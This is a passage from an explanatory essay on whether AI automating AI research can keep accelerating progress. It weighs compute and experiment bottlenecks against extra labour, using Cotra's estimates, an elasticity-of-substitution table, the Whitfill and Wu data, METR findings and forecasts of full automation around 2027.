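Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers use it for experiments as well as for training finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Some of what looks like AI's contribution to research is also extra compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Running more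 copies of the same model increases research effort by adding resources, but feedback in the growth model requires the models to get better at research.

### Whether experiments limit the feedback

AI can do the work of researchers, but a training experiment still needs as many chips unless the AI finds a more efficient way to run it. If research needs both labour and experiments, a large increase in labour alone may achieve little.

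Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much labour it would take to double the rate of progress. Overall progress comes from training compute and algorithms, whose growth rates add together. If each contributed one unit of growth and compute's contribution stayed the same, algorithms would have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. If algorithms already contributed two thirds of the total, their contribution would have to rise 2.5-fold. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that algorithmic progress would have to speed up two- to threefold.

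She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. With no extra compute for experiments, a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. She raises this estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when progress is fast. Here, ten times as much labour means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than a team ten times the size. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, although such reports may be too optimistic.

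This calculation depends most on the square-root rule. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 when the inputs are needed in fixed proportions and rises as substitution becomes easier. The following illustration gives labour and experiments equal weight and keeps the amount of experiments fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
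|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cotra's square-root rule) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour could readily replace compute. When they accounted for frontier experiments getting more expensive as models grow, the two became strong complements, so adding more of one was nearly useless when the other was scarce. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to decide between the versions.

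If METR's estimate of AI's contribution is right, it rules out the top row of the table. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that labour has grown much faster than before and compute has not, so under fixed proportions progress would hardly have changed. But he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, which is the more plausible version of the objection. The second row shows how, since ten times the labour brings a 1.8-fold gain and further labour adds almost nothing. A single observed speed-up of about twofold fits this row and the one below it equally well. In that lower row, a similar gain would need only four times the labour, and further labour would continue to help.

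Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment found no clear bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns ahead. This is evidence against a limit being close, but a limit of the kind in the second row would be easy to miss until labour had grown much more.

Davidson also raises the possibility that many of the best algorithms become useful only in very large training runs. Even very capable AI researchers could not benefit from these algorithms if they were limited to the present scale. If so, past algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and historical trends overstate what extra labour could achieve by itself.

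Other parts of the work can limit progress in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses one unit of compute, cutting one process's use a hundredfold reduces the total from 2 units to 1.01. Further improvements to that process can save at most another 0.01 units, so a burst of rapid progress ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine, which shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent, is a small example.

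Software engineering shows how hard it is to find such limits in practice. *When AI builds itself* recounts that Anthropic's staff at first wrote all their code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that edited entire files. By the second quarter of 2026, each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, reasons that if coding used to take half of engineers' time and every piece of code still required the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore means that the other work per line has shrunk. Perhaps AI has taken over much of it, or perhaps engineers now write a lot of code that was previously not worth the effort, in which case research has sped up much less than eightfold.

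Money could relieve a shortage of compute. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to train still better models. This loop does not require AI to do any research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms, and electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, consider the possible bottlenecks and do not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They conclude that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

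Forecasters disagree about how likely that is. Lifland and colleagues all expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Davidson thinks METR's findings suggest that full automation of AI research is closer, but give only moderate support to the idea that progress will then keep accelerating.

These views differ less in practice than they seem to, because fast progress can be enough even if it doesn't accelerate. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods extends the recent pace in a straight line and still gives a date before the end of 2027. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the feedback then dies out.
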